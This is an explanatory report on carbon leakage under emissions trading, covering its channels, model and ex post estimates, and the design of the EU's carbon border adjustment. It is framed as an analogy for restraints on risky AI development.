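# Carbon leakage and border carbon adjustment as a model for the leakage of risky AI development

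## What carbon leakage is and how it happens

When a rule restrains only some of the producers of a harm, part of the harm may move to producers the rule does not bind. For about twenty years, climate economists have studied how much of it moves. They call this carbon leakage, which means a rise in emissions outside a climate policy's reach that the policy itself causes. In the textbook case, the European Union charges its steelmakers for the carbon dioxide they emit. A steelmaker in a country with no such charge then wins some of their customers, and its emissions rise as theirs fall.

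Restraints on risky AI development raise the same question. A restraint could come from a government, a public shareholder (a state body that owns part of a company and votes its shares) or a developer that binds itself. Any of these would bind only some of the companies that train the most capable AI models, and a common objection is that the others would then do the risky work instead. Climate policy offers a comparison because governments have restrained some emitters and not others for two decades, while economists have tried to measure how much of the emissions moved to the unrestrained ones.

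### Carbon prices and free allowances

Carbon pricing makes emitters pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide they release. A government can set the price with a tax, without fixing how far emissions fall. Or it can limit emissions and let trading set the price, as in an emissions trading system (ETS). The government caps the total emissions of a group of plants and issues allowances up to that cap, one for each tonne. Every plant must hand in one allowance for each tonne it emits. Plants that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare allowances to plants that would find cuts expensive. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) counts 38 such systems in operation in 2025, together covering about 23% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Carbon taxes and other rules cover some of the rest, but much of it has no carbon price.

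Governments can auction the allowances or give some of them away to industries that might otherwise lose business to foreign rivals, which is called free allocation. A plant that emits 100 tonnes and receives 80 free allowances has to buy only 20. It still has a reason to emit less, because it can sell any allowance it does not use.

Whether free allowances protect against leakage depends on how they are allocated. If a plant receives the same number regardless of output, it may profit most by cutting production and selling the spare allowances. If the number rises and falls with output, producing at home stays worthwhile. Free allocation has also given some companies windfall profits. *Forms and Channels of Carbon Leakage* (Görlach and Zelljadt, 2018), a report for the German Environment Agency, cites evidence that industrial firms in the EU's emissions trading system raised their prices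 as if they had paid for allowances they received free, and kept the difference. The larger objection is that an economy cannot stop emitting while its heavy industry stays sheltered from the carbon price. The EU is now phasing out free allocation for the goods on which it charges importers.

### The leakage rate

Economists express leakage as a percentage of the cut that a policy achieves:

Leakage rate = (rise in emissions outside the policy's reach ÷ cut in emissions inside it) × 100%

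Suppose a carbon price cuts emissions at home by 100 tonnes but raises them abroad by 14 tonnes. The leakage rate is 14 ÷ 100, or 14%, and the world emits 86 tonnes less than it would have without the policy. At 100%, the policy would only change where emissions occur. Above 100%, it would increase global emissions. Görlach and Zelljadt consider this possible but unlikely, because foreign producers would have to replace practically all of the lost output and emit more per unit. Leakage can also be negative. If the policy reduces emissions abroad by 10 tonnes, the rate is −10% and the world emits 110 tonnes less.

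People can disagree about whether a given leakage rate is acceptable. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, an issue brief from the American research institute Resources for the Future, compares cases in which a policy cuts emissions by 100 tonnes. If emissions elsewhere rise by 95 tonnes, total emissions still fall by 5, but hardly any politician would want to defend the policy. If they rise by 20 or 30 tonnes, most of the reduction remains, but the policy can still be defeated if people debate only the leaked tonnes.

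It is hard to show that a climate policy causes emissions elsewhere, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy. Every leakage rate therefore compares what happened, or what a model predicts, with a hypothetical baseline. Industry also moves because of wages, growing markets, energy prices, exchange rates and access to ports. Görlach and Zelljadt point out that aluminium production in the EU had been shrinking since the late 1990s, well before the EU began to trade allowances in 2005. The EU's share of world steel output fell from about a quarter at the turn of the century to 11%, mostly because of enormous construction in China, for which Chinese mills supplied the steel. These changes are not carbon leakage. Carbon-intensive imports don't prove leakage by themselves either. Making internationally traded products accounts for about 25% of all greenhouse gas emissions,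 according to *Carbon Leakage, Consumption, and Trade* (Grubb, Jordan and colleagues, 2022), but only the part that differences in climate policy have shifted counts as leakage.

### The channels

Leakage happens most quickly through lost market share. A carbon price raises the cost of making steel or cement at home. A producer that raises its prices in response loses some customers to foreign suppliers, while one that holds its prices earns less and becomes less attractive to investors. Grubb and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for the policy as well as for the firm, because the policy is partly meant to raise prices. Unless steel costs more, builders and carmakers have little reason to use less of it or look for a cleaner substitute. A smelter or mill can even become less competitive because of carbon it did not emit, when power stations pass on their own carbon costs in the electricity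 bill.

The resulting rise in foreign output depends on how much idle capacity foreign producers have. Görlach and Zelljadt note that mills already running at full capacity cannot take extra orders, so this kind of leakage is smaller in a boom than in a slump. Because it requires no new plants, it can begin soon after costs diverge and can reverse when they converge again.

Investment moves more slowly, but the shift lasts. Grubb and colleagues explain that companies in these industries rarely move existing plants abroad, because the plants are too expensive and heavy. Instead, new plants get built elsewhere. The early signs are subtle, such as a company putting off maintenance or skipping the refurbishment of an old furnace because it expects carbon costs to reduce its returns. Once a foreign plant is built, it will run for decades, so a government that later dropped its carbon price would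 not get the plant back. Investment can still begin to shift within a few years. Chen and colleagues found studies of China's pilot trading systems that detected shifts only three years after the start, at an average carbon price of about $5 a tonne.

Emissions can also leak through fuel prices, even if no factory loses a customer. When a large economy burns less oil, gas or coal and producers keep extracting as much as before, the world price falls, and buyers in countries without a carbon price burn more. Their extra demand pushes the price partway back up, which limits the effect but does not cancel it. In several economic models, this channel causes more leakage than lost sales and shifted investment do.

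Görlach and Zelljadt observe that the models behind that result treat oil producers as competitors who take the market price as given, whereas the OPEC countries, a group of large exporters, might respond to weaker demand by pumping less. That would keep the price up and reduce leakage. But owners of oil or coal who expect strict climate policy in future may sell more now, while the price is good. Economists call this the green paradox, and Resources for the Future describes it as a kind of leakage through time, since emissions rise before the policy takes effect. Fuel prices can respond to such news within days, while power stations, furnaces and cars take longer to change.

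Technology can work against leakage. A carbon price encourages firms to develop cleaner processes, which become cheaper with use. Eventually firms abroad adopt them to save money, whether or not they pay for carbon, and their emissions fall. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, said this spillover of learning could change the choice of technology in regions with few or no emissions constraints. The effect is slow and hard to measure, and Chen and colleagues found no measurement of it in the studies they reviewed of existing emissions trading systems. A leakage rate calculated only from trade or investment data therefore omits this effect and is probably too high.

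Income effects follow from the others and are the least understood. If carbon pricing makes a country poorer, its people buy less of everything, including imports, and foreign factories emit less. If the same policy shifts sales to other countries and makes their fuel cheaper, people there have more to spend, and they spend some of it on carbon-intensive goods. It is unclear which effect is larger. Chen and colleagues cite two studies that argue the income channel can produce negative leakage and one that finds it adds to leakage. They also say that earlier reviews largely overlooked this channel.

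Emissions can leak without crossing a border. Internal leakage is a shift of emissions to unregulated producers within the same country, sector or company group. Many trading systems exempt plants below a certain size, and in work reviewed by Chen and colleagues, such thresholds push resources towards small, exempt firms, which are often dirtier. A company with one plant inside the system and another outside can shift output between them, possibly faster than a foreign rival could win the business. Leakage can also occur between fuels. If a trading system covers only power stations and electricity becomes more expensive, some households and firms will burn gas or oil on their own premises instead. This type of leakage can also be negative, since in some models output in the uncovered sectors declines too.

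### A steel mill in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A home mill emits 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and an allowance to emit one tonne costs €80. A foreign mill pays nothing for carbon. Both mills can make a tonne of steel for €600 before carbon costs, and shipping a tonne from the foreign mill to the home market costs €50. Where the government gives free allowances, the home mill receives 1.6 per tonne of steel it produces and buys the remaining 0.4.

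| Cost per tonne of steel | No free allowances | 1.6 free allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon cost at home | 2.0 × €80 = €160 | 0.4 × €80 = €32 |
| Home steel in all | €760 | €632 |
| Foreign steel, delivered | €650 | €650 |
| Cheaper supplier | Foreign, by €110 | Home, by €18 |

Without free allowances, the carbon cost is far larger than the cost of shipping, and the home mill loses its price-conscious customers. With them, the cost of shipping is enough to keep the foreign steel out. The foreign mill becomes the cheaper supplier when the carbon price rises above €25 a tonne without free allowances (€50 ÷ 2.0), or €125 with them (€50 ÷ 0.4).

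Transport costs matter more for products that are heavy relative to their price. If shipping had cost €170, the home mill would have kept its market even without free allowances. Cement comes close to this case, and Görlach and Zelljadt cite a study of the Italian cement industry in which leakage depended more on transport costs than on the price of emissions. However, transport costs protect a mill only in its home market. When it sells to a third country, a rival may be as close to the customer or closer.

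The leakage rate depends on how dirty the replacement steel is, as well as on costs. Suppose a carbon price causes home mills to lose a million tonnes of steel sales, which lowers their emissions by 2 million tonnes, and leads the mills still running to cut their emissions by another 8 million. Home emissions then fall by 10 million tonnes. If foreign mills replace all the lost steel and emit 2.5 tonnes for each tonne they make, their emissions rise by 2.5 million tonnes and the leakage rate is 25%. If they melt scrap with hydroelectric power and emit only 0.5 tonnes per tonne of steel, their emissions rise by half a million tonnes and the rate is 5%.

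### Lost sales and leaked emissions

In both versions of the example, the home mills lose the same million tonnes of sales, and presumably the same jobs, but the harm to the climate differs. Loss of competitiveness is therefore separate from leakage of emissions. *Climate policy and the 'carbon haven' effect* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) also distinguishes them, noting that production that shifts to countries with laxer climate policy reduces the environmental benefit of the home country's policy and may also damage the home economy.

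Either can happen without the other. Aluminium smelters have been moving to places with reliable hydropower, which Görlach and Zelljadt call "clean leakage". Such a move can hurt the place the smelter leaves while total emissions fall. They also report two competing views of what generally happens. One is that dirty industries move to countries with lax rules to save money by using dirty methods. The other is that a plant's age matters more than its location, so a new mill built to compete on the world market will usually be at least as clean as the old one it replaces.

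Emissions can also leak without an obvious loss of business. This can happen through the fuel-price channel, or when a multinational company lowers output at its German mill and raises it at its mill overseas. The company's market share stays the same, so anyone looking for leakage in market shares would miss it.

Talk of protecting "our" competitiveness also overlooks differences between domestic firms. Resources for the Future warns that people often treat the two kinds of leakage as one because this lets them justify protecting industry on environmental grounds. Such protection may favor the wrong firms. A new low-carbon steelmaker competes with old coal-fired mills at home as well as with importers, and aid to the old mills makes it harder for the new firm to find investors. The economist Michael Porter argued in 1991 that well-designed environmental rules push firms to find efficiencies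 they had been missing, so that regulation costs them less than it seems to or leaves them better off. Economists still disagree about how often this happens, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that every carbon price reduces competitiveness.

### What the other countries have promised

Whether moving emissions abroad raises the global total depends on what the country receiving them has promised. If the 14 tonnes from the earlier case go to a country with no limit on its emissions, the policy saves only 86 tonnes. If they go to a country that has set an absolute ceiling and will keep to it, the government there has to cut 14 tonnes somewhere else, perhaps in transport or heating, and the policy still saves the full 100 tonnes.

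Görlach and Zelljadt also point out that an emissions ceiling has no effect if the country would never have reached it. A target that allows emissions to grow with the economy permits some of the increase from a new factory, because the factory adds to national income as well as to emissions.

A national emissions cap in the home country can make leakage worse. Suppose the cap covers steel and many other sectors, and the country always emits right up to it. A cut of 100 tonnes in steel then lets other sectors emit 100 tonnes more, so emissions at home do not fall. If the country that receives the lost production has no comparable cap, the 14 tonnes emitted there increase the global total.

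The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was close to the worst arrangement for keeping leakage from raising global emissions. It set binding limits for industrialised countries and none for the rest, so emissions that leaked from the first group to the second added in full to the global total. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country has announced a target, and Görlach and Zelljadt conclude that almost any country that might receive leaked production now has to weigh the new industry against its own pledge. But these targets fall well short of a worldwide ceiling. The agreement does not oblige countries to hit them, they are too weak in total, and they come in several forms, so leakage can still add to global emissions. Even where a ceiling does hold, a country that loses a steelworks will still mind, and the fear of more closures may stop its government from promising deeper cuts.

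Promises also affect how much investment moves. Investors need decades to recover the cost of a steel mill, and a country without a carbon price today may introduce one in that time. After President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, Görlach and Zelljadt doubted that investors should treat this as a reason to build there, since many American states and cities objected and a later president might rejoin. The next president did rejoin in 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025.

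## How large carbon leakage has been

Economists' ex ante estimates, which are model predictions, put leakage at a bit more than a quarter of the emissions cut on average. Ex post estimates, which are measured from data after a policy has run, are mostly lower, although they leave out some of what the models count. Leakage would have to be near 100% for a carbon price to be pointless because foreign factories emit the carbon instead.

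Chen and colleagues reviewed both kinds of evidence on emissions trading systems. They found 79 relevant studies in two databases of journal articles, then dropped the ex post studies with a medium or high risk of bias, which left 64. Most of these concern the EU, the United States or China, so the review provides little evidence on newer systems elsewhere.

### What the models predict

Twenty-five of the modelling studies report leakage rates that can be compared, ranging from −8.25% to 90% with a mean of 27.27%. Chen and colleagues call this average illustrative and warn against applying it to any particular system. Some older models give higher rates. The International Monetary Fund working paper *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021) cites a 2005 model by Babiker in which the rate ranges from 25% to 130%, depending on how competitive the markets are and how readily buyers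 substitute one country's steel or chemicals for another's.

To find out why the models differ so much, Chen and colleagues ran a meta-regression, a statistical analysis in which each published estimate is one data point. They used 217 estimates from the 25 studies. The predicted leakage rate falls by about 4.7 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of world emissions that the policy covers. A coalition covering 40% of world emissions should therefore have a leakage rate about 14 points lower than an otherwise similar coalition covering 10%. This makes sense because each country that joins leaves one fewer place for emissions to go.

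Leakage also depends on which countries join the coalition. In one model that the review cites, by Paroussos and others, leakage through lost competitiveness drops from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's effort, because China has a huge market and energy-intensive industry. In another, by Boeters and Bollen, fuel exporters are important members of a coalition because they influence how much leakage can occur through fuel prices.

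Measures against leakage reduce the predicted rate by about 9 points. Chen and colleagues looked at two of them. Border carbon adjustment, a charge on imports that evens out carbon costs between home and foreign producers, lowers the rate by almost 8 points. A subsidy that rises with a plant's output, which free allowances can also provide, has an estimated effect of 6.5 points. However, only about 11% of the estimates include such a subsidy, and the effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Neither measure stops leakage through fuel prices, so the models still predict some leakage with either in place.

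The type of model affects estimated leakage rates more than anti-leakage measures do. Many studies use computable general equilibrium models, which simulate a whole economy and let prices adjust until supply matches demand in every market. These give rates about 17 percentage points lower than other models, many of which cover only energy or a single heavy industry, possibly because adjustments elsewhere in the economy soften the effect. But two earlier reviews found higher rates in the whole-economy models, so this result is not settled.

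In the regression, the estimated effect of the carbon price on leakage is slightly negative and close to zero, even though a higher price should increase leakage by widening the cost gap between home and foreign producers. Part of the reason is that in most whole-economy models, the modeller chooses the emissions cut and the model calculates the price needed to achieve it. That price then depends on the size of the coalition, whether there is a border charge, and everything else in the model. Comparing prices across such studies is therefore a poor way to predict what would happen if a government raised its price and changed nothing else.

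### What researchers measured afterwards

The ex post studies in the review look for leakage in four places. For each, Chen and colleagues pooled the results into an average effect with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data. If the interval includes zero, the data are consistent with no effect.

| Where leakage might show up | Studies | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
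|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity trade between American states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Emissions moved within companies | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

Only the interval for investment excludes zero. This is the clearest ex post sign of leakage in the review, and it is based on 25 estimates from four studies.

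These pooled effects describe changes in imports, power generation, emissions at sister plants, or the number and value of investments, so none of them is a leakage rate. The 1.07, for example, does not mean that emissions abroad rose by 107% of the cut at home. Calculating a leakage rate also requires knowing how many tonnes of emissions the change represents and how many tonnes the policy cut at home.

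Misch and Wingender point out that studies of trade often leave out the cut in home emissions. Suppose a carbon price raises the carbon in a country's imports by 3%, and those imports contain 200 million tonnes. Emissions abroad then rise by 6 million tonnes. If the policy cut home emissions by 60 million tonnes, the leakage rate is 10%, but if it cut them by only 12 million, the rate is 50%, even though the effect on trade is the same. So the size of a policy's effect on trade or investment isn't enough to show whether the leakage rate is high or low. The investment figures are also uncertain because a new foreign subsidiary might run a coal-fired furnace or an office.

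Measured leakage comes closest to modelled leakage in electricity. Power crosses state lines easily, and some American states have carbon prices that their neighbours lack. The studies cover California's trading system and the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which covers power stations in several northeastern states. Separating the results by fuel, Chen and colleagues found a small but statistically significant rise in coal power outside the regulated states (0.05, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.09). The estimated rise in other power, largely from gas, was much bigger but very uncertain (0.39, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.83). In the northeast, utilities bought more power from gas plants across the state line instead of making their own coal plants more efficient. Emissions leaked to the neighbouring states, but total emissions could still fall because gas replaced coal.

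Models of these American cases give high leakage rates. Caron and others estimate 45% for California's system, and Daubanes and others estimate 42% when gas replaces coal. Daubanes and others add that the United States exported more of the unwanted coal while world gas production grew, which might push total leakage above 100%. This is one of the few serious arguments for a rate that high, and it depends on including effects in fuel markets around the world.

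### From trade flows to leakage rates

If European carbon costs drive away business, imports should grow most in the sectors where those costs are highest. Naegele and Zaklan (2017), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, looked for this pattern. They combined a global database of trade and production with official records from the EU's emissions trading system, and calculated both the value of traded goods and the carbon emitted in making them. Using four measures of the policy's strictness, they found no evidence of leakage.

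This null result doesn't seem to be due to carbon costs being too similar across sectors. In preliminary work for a conference, *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, the same two economists found that the cost of carbon ranged from 0.1% to 50% of a product's price, but they still saw no link with imports. A later study by Wang and Kuusi, included in Chen and colleagues' review, used newer data on the carbon in imports and did find a small amount of leakage from the EU system.

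Past carbon prices were low and varied little, so Misch and Wingender used energy prices instead, which differ much more between countries, largely because of taxes. A fuel tax raises the cost of running a furnace much as a carbon price does. Their data cover 38 countries and 21 sectors from 2005 to 2015. When energy prices in a sector rise by 1%, the sector's emissions fall by about 0.52% and the carbon in its exports falls by about 0.32%. The carbon in imports hardly changes. On this evidence, firms facing higher energy prices lose more customers abroad than at home. Misch and Wingender suggest that this may be why some earlier studies found so little leakage.

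They then turned these responses into leakage rates:

Leakage rate = (fall in carbon exported + rise in carbon imported) ÷ fall in home emissions

The formula assumes that foreign customers keep buying the same amount of carbon-intensive output, but from other suppliers. For the United States, a 1% rise in energy prices lowers exported carbon by about 0.83 million tonnes, raises imported carbon by about 0.16 million tonnes and cuts domestic emissions by about 14.5 million tonnes. The leakage rate is therefore (0.83 + 0.16) ÷ 14.5, or about 7%. The unweighted average across all 38 countries is 25%.

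Two more recent OECD studies also estimate leakage rates directly. In *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing*, Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024) used satellite data to track emissions from individual cement and steel plants in 140 countries, and matched each plant to the carbon price it faced. The average price rose from $1.40 a tonne in January 2015 to $10.90 in December 2021, and the price gap between trading partners more than quadrupled. Plants cut their emissions by 1.3% on average for every extra dollar in the carbon price.

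To estimate how much of this cut leaked, they used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. They could then attribute to carbon pricing any further change in trade that followed the gap in carbon prices. They estimate that leakage through trade offset 13% of the domestic cuts. This leakage came from a larger volume of imports, and they found no sign that countries had switched to dirtier suppliers. The working paper behind the study, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, calls the 13% the result of "back-of-the-envelope calculations", so it is a rough estimate.

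*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) also used a gravity model, to estimate a leakage rate for each of 14 manufacturing sectors in each of 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median rate is around 3% and the mean is 14%. If the mean counts every country-sector pair equally, the half with the higher rates must average at least 25%. A government that relied on the median would badly underestimate leakage in its worst-affected industries.

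Leakage also depends on the kind of policy. Carbon taxes and trading systems raised both the volume of imports and the carbon emitted per unit imported, while support for clean technology and regulations that don't price carbon tended to make imports cleaner. The result for carbon taxes and trading systems differs from that of Teusch and colleagues, who found that cement and steel imports grew but did not come from dirtier countries. Both could be right, since Teusch and colleagues studied only those two industries and the other study covers most of manufacturing.

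### Shifts inside companies

Multinational companies ought to be especially prone to leakage, because they already have plants in several countries. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, studied 1,122 such companies from 2007 to 2014, of which 261 had plants in the EU's emissions trading system. Their data came from the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects companies' emissions figures by country or region.

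Because the trading system exempts small plants, some multinationals operating in Europe own regulated plants and others do not. The study compared how the European share of each company's worldwide emissions changed in the two groups over the same years. If regulated companies were moving production out of Europe, their share should have fallen relative to the others'. It did not, even among the energy-intensive companies that the European Commission considered most at risk. The data rule out a leakage rate above 14% within these companies.

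The regulated companies also cut emissions outside Europe, which would be negative leakage. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues offer two explanations. A company may develop cleaner technology for its European plants and install it everywhere. Or its costs may rise enough that it raises prices and sells less worldwide, so its foreign plants also produce less. The study only measures emissions within each company, so it cannot show whether customers switched to another company.

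China's regional pilot schemes produced the opposite result. Two studies in the review, by Cui and others and by He and Chen, found that regulated firms transferred emissions to unregulated firms with the same owner. This internal leakage occurred despite the pilots' low carbon prices. Moving production to a sister firm in the next province is probably easier than moving it to another country, because the currency and national laws stay the same and the firm keeps many of its suppliers.

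But that cannot be the whole explanation, because companies in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, which also have regional systems, cut emissions at their unregulated sites as well as at their regulated ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to national circumstances and call for more research. They mention that economies which use energy inefficiently may respond more strongly to a carbon price, which might help explain how such a low price had an effect in China.

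### Where companies build

D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2022), in *Environmental Policy and Investment Location*, studied about 4,000 European firms that invested in new productive capacity from 2005 to 2012. They left out purchases of existing companies, since a firm may buy a foreign rival for its brand or patents. They used each firm's emissions to estimate how heavily its output depended on energy, and from this calculated what the firm would expect to pay for carbon in each country where it might build. They tested whether a higher expected cost in a country made the firm less likely to build there.

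It did, and the effect was strongest for the dirtiest firms. When D'Arcangelo and Galeotti repeated the analysis with an industry average in place of each firm's own figure, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Two firms that make nearly the same product can emit very different amounts, and the dirtier one has more reason to build abroad. An industry average hides this difference, so the many studies that rely on such averages may miss some leakage.

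The estimated investment losses were small. Allowances cost €13.52 on average over those years. In the model, Europe would have lost about €443 million of investment in total if they had cost €30, and about €73 million, or 0.17% of investment in the area, if the EU had given out no free allowances. Over the same period, the EU gave out around 2 billion free allowances a year, worth roughly €27 billion at the average price. Not all of these were meant to keep firms from leaving, but D'Arcangelo and Galeotti conclude that the investment retained does not by itself justify the scheme.

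Other studies agree that carbon prices shift some investment but differ on which firms respond. Borghesi and others found that regulated Italian manufacturers opened slightly more foreign subsidiaries, and that production at their new and existing foreign subsidiaries rose by more, especially in industries that trade a lot. In Germany, Koch and Basse Mama found a clear increase in foreign investment only among a small group of firms. These firms had less capital tied up in plant and machinery, which made it easier for them to move, and they were outside the heavy industries on the EU's list of sectors at risk of carbon leakage.

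The studies of China's pilot systems found that firms invested more both in parts of China without a carbon price and abroad. China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of overseas infrastructure and investment, made some of the investment abroad cheaper and less risky. The effect of carbon pricing is hard to isolate because other policies can encourage the same firms to go abroad at the same time.

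### Why models and measurements disagree

A model that predicts 27% leakage and a study that finds none may be measuring different things. Many models include leakage through fuel prices. An ex post study that compares regulated firms with unregulated ones cannot detect this leakage, because both groups face the same world price and the effect cancels out. Misch and Wingender left the fuel-price channel out of their calculation and acknowledge that their rates may be too low as a result.

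Many of the models assume that capital cannot move between countries, so they leave out companies that respond to a carbon price by building their next plant elsewhere. They therefore probably underestimate leakage through investment, where the ex post evidence of leakage is strongest. The models also base their trade responses on how buyers reacted to past price differences, and buyers might react differently to a much larger difference.

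The policies economists have been able to measure were also mild. Between 2005 and 2012, the yearly average price of an EU allowance ranged from €0.72 in 2007 to €22.67 in 2008. Exempt and unpriced plants kept the worldwide average carbon price in steel and cement very low even in 2021. The EU also protected most of its industry with free allowances. CE Delft, a Dutch consultancy, reports that by the end of 2009, sectors accounting for 95% of industrial emissions had qualified as exposed to leakage. A model of a high carbon price without free allowances describes a policy that Europe had not tried during the years most of these studies cover.

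Carbon leakage can be hard to detect. Studies of European trade find that recessions, shifts in demand and electricity prices affected imports more than carbon costs did, and these larger effects could hide a small amount of leakage. Trade data also usually cover whole sectors, so they may not show that a few heavily polluting firms have moved.

Neither method gives a complete figure for leakage. The ex post results are evidence against the highest predictions for leakage through trade in goods. If half of all emissions cuts in European manufacturing had leaked this way, the studies of imports should have found clear signs of it despite the other changes. The results provide much less evidence about leakage through fuel prices, and no comparable body of measurements exists to check the models' predictions there.

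### Whether leakage will stay small

Researchers have found little leakage so far, but for heavy industry this is weak evidence that little will occur in the future. The EU gave exposed industries free allowances to prevent leakage, so we would expect low leakage if they worked. The EU is now phasing out free allowances for several of the goods these industries make, and in recent years allowances have cost several times their 2005 to 2012 average of €13.52. *Carbon Adjustment Mechanisms*, a 2020 analysis published by the German Council of Economic Experts, warned that free allocation might not be enough to prevent leakage as carbon prices rose.

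The protection may also have limited emissions cuts. According to D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, the EU's power sector halved its emissions after trading began in 2005. Cement and steel producers, which got free allowances for about four-fifths of their emissions, hardly reduced theirs. If a policy barely cuts emissions at home, there is little for other countries to offset. The absence of leakage in those industries is therefore partly a sign that the policy had not yet put much pressure on them to cut emissions.

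Some evidence suggests that leakage could stay modest without free allowances. In the simulation by D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, removing all of them barely changed where firms built. But that simulation kept allowance prices at their historical level, and the simulation with a €30 price kept the free allowances. Neither combined a higher price with the loss of free allowances, which is closer to what European industry now faces. Both also assume that firms would respond to larger costs as they did to small ones.

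That assumption may be wrong. Misch and Wingender warn that a large price increase may trigger a different kind of response than a small one would. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues describe how this could happen inside a multinational. At a low carbon price, new technology isn't worth the expense, and the company may shift a little output abroad. At a moderate price, it invests in cleaner processes that its foreign plants can use too, which can make leakage negative. At a much higher price, so little production may remain in Europe that the investment no longer pays, and leakage becomes positive again. This is a theoretical model, and nobody knows at what price a real steelmaker would reach the last stage.

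Surveys of managers are also inconclusive. In a survey of about 800 manufacturers in six EU countries, firms in the trading system were more likely than others to say that future carbon pricing might lead them to downsize by up to 10% in Europe. Managers know better than outsiders what would happen in their own firms, but they also have a reason to overstate the risk of leaving, because a firm that seems likely to leave has a better claim to free allowances.

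The Chinese pilots had low carbon prices and still produced measurable leakage. Firms' options for avoiding the price seem to have mattered more than its level. A prediction for European steel should therefore consider not only the carbon price but also how easily buyers can import, how much spare capacity foreign mills have and whether importers will pay for carbon too.

The measurements show that carbon pricing under past conditions cut emissions without most of the cut being offset by increases elsewhere, through trade or within companies. They do not give a leakage rate for an unprotected steel industry facing a high carbon price. That rate could well be above the 13% that Teusch and colleagues found for cement and steel, and they suggest that free allocation and small gaps between carbon prices may have lowered their figure.

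### Where leakage is largest

Leakage is highest in industries that emit a lot and sell to buyers who can easily switch suppliers. Hemmerlé and colleagues find much higher rates in basic metals than in most of manufacturing. Misch and Wingender find that when energy prices rise, the exports of energy-intensive industries fall by about as much as those of other industries, but their emissions seem to fall by less, probably because they have few substitutes for the fuel they burn. Their leakage rate is therefore higher for the same loss of trade, because the domestic cut in emissions is smaller. Emissions from electricity generation leak readily wherever a power line connects a regulated state to an unregulated one. In shipping and aviation, which emissions trading systems have covered only more recently, models suggest that leakage depends heavily on how easily operators can change their routes.

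Small, open economies have higher leakage rates than large ones. Misch and Wingender estimate 42% for Norway and 44% for Luxembourg, compared with 7% for the United States. The carbon in Norway's exports equals about 63% of its home emissions in the sectors studied, compared with about 9% for the United States, so a cost increase that drives away foreign customers has a much larger effect on Norway. The calculation applies the same average responses to every country, so it captures differences in trade but not in how firms behave. When Misch and Wingender treat 15 western European countries as a single economy, the rate is 15%, lower than for any of them alone. This is because much of their trade is with one another, and a shared carbon price gives a German buyer no reason to switch to French steel.

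Estimates of leakage also depend on the period studied. Studies have found small effects on goods trade, which can respond quickly, and clearer effects on investment, which shifts more slowly. A study that ends three or four years after a carbon price begins will include the lost sales and some of the new plants, but very little of the spread of cleaner technology, which lowers emissions abroad.

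## How the EU's carbon border charge works

The EU is starting to charge importers for carbon as it withdraws free allowances from its own heavy industry. *Regulation (EU) 2023/956 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which legislators amended in October 2025, sets up the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). Importers of certain goods must hand over one certificate for each tonne of greenhouse gas that producers emitted in making the goods. The price of a certificate follows that of an allowance in the EU's emissions trading system.

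In the earlier example of two steel mills, the home mill without free allowances sold its steel for €760 a tonne and the foreign mill delivered for €650. If the foreign steel also bears a carbon cost of €160 (2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, at €80 each), its delivered price rises to €810. The two carbon costs cancel out, and the home mill is cheaper by the €50 it costs to ship the foreign steel. But a foreign mill that emits only 0.5 tonnes per tonne of steel would face a carbon cost of only €40 and deliver for €690, so it would still undercut the home mill.

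The charge therefore depends on how a product was made, which may be impossible to tell from the finished product. Importers can bring in steel no matter how high the emissions from making it, as long as they pay for those emissions.

The charge has applied to emissions in imported goods since 1 January 2026, but importers cannot buy the certificates used to pay it until February 2027. As of December 2026, they owe money for almost a year of imports and have not yet paid any.

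### Which goods and importers it covers

The CBAM covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. The steel goods it covers include rails, pipes, screws and bolts, but not scrap. On 1 December 2026, legislators provisionally agreed to add 417 goods made with significant amounts of steel or aluminium, starting in 2028 (Shah and Meijer, 2026, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*).

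The charge covers carbon dioxide for every product on the list, nitrous oxide for many fertilisers, and perfluorocarbons, a group of very potent greenhouse gases, for aluminium. For cement and fertilisers, the importer must also include emissions from generating the electricity the plant used. For steel, aluminium and hydrogen, only the plant's direct emissions count, which leaves out a lot of the carbon dioxide emitted in making aluminium with coal power.

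The EU has no authority over a steel mill in India, so the regulation places the legal duties on the importer. Before bringing in goods, an importer must apply to the authorities of its member state to become an "authorised CBAM declarant". It must show that it can meet its financial obligations and has not seriously or repeatedly broken customs, tax or market abuse rules. A company that has existed for less than two full financial years must also provide a guarantee, usually from a bank, for the certificates it expects to owe. A business based outside the EU must import through a customs representative, who takes on these duties.

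Importers are exempt if they bring in no more than 50 tonnes of covered goods in a calendar year, counting all products together. The exemption does not apply to electricity or hydrogen. According to the European Parliament's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism*, a summary of the 2025 amendment, legislators introduced the 50-tonne limit mainly to reduce paperwork and costs for companies in the EU, particularly smaller ones. It replaced an exemption for consignments worth up to €150.

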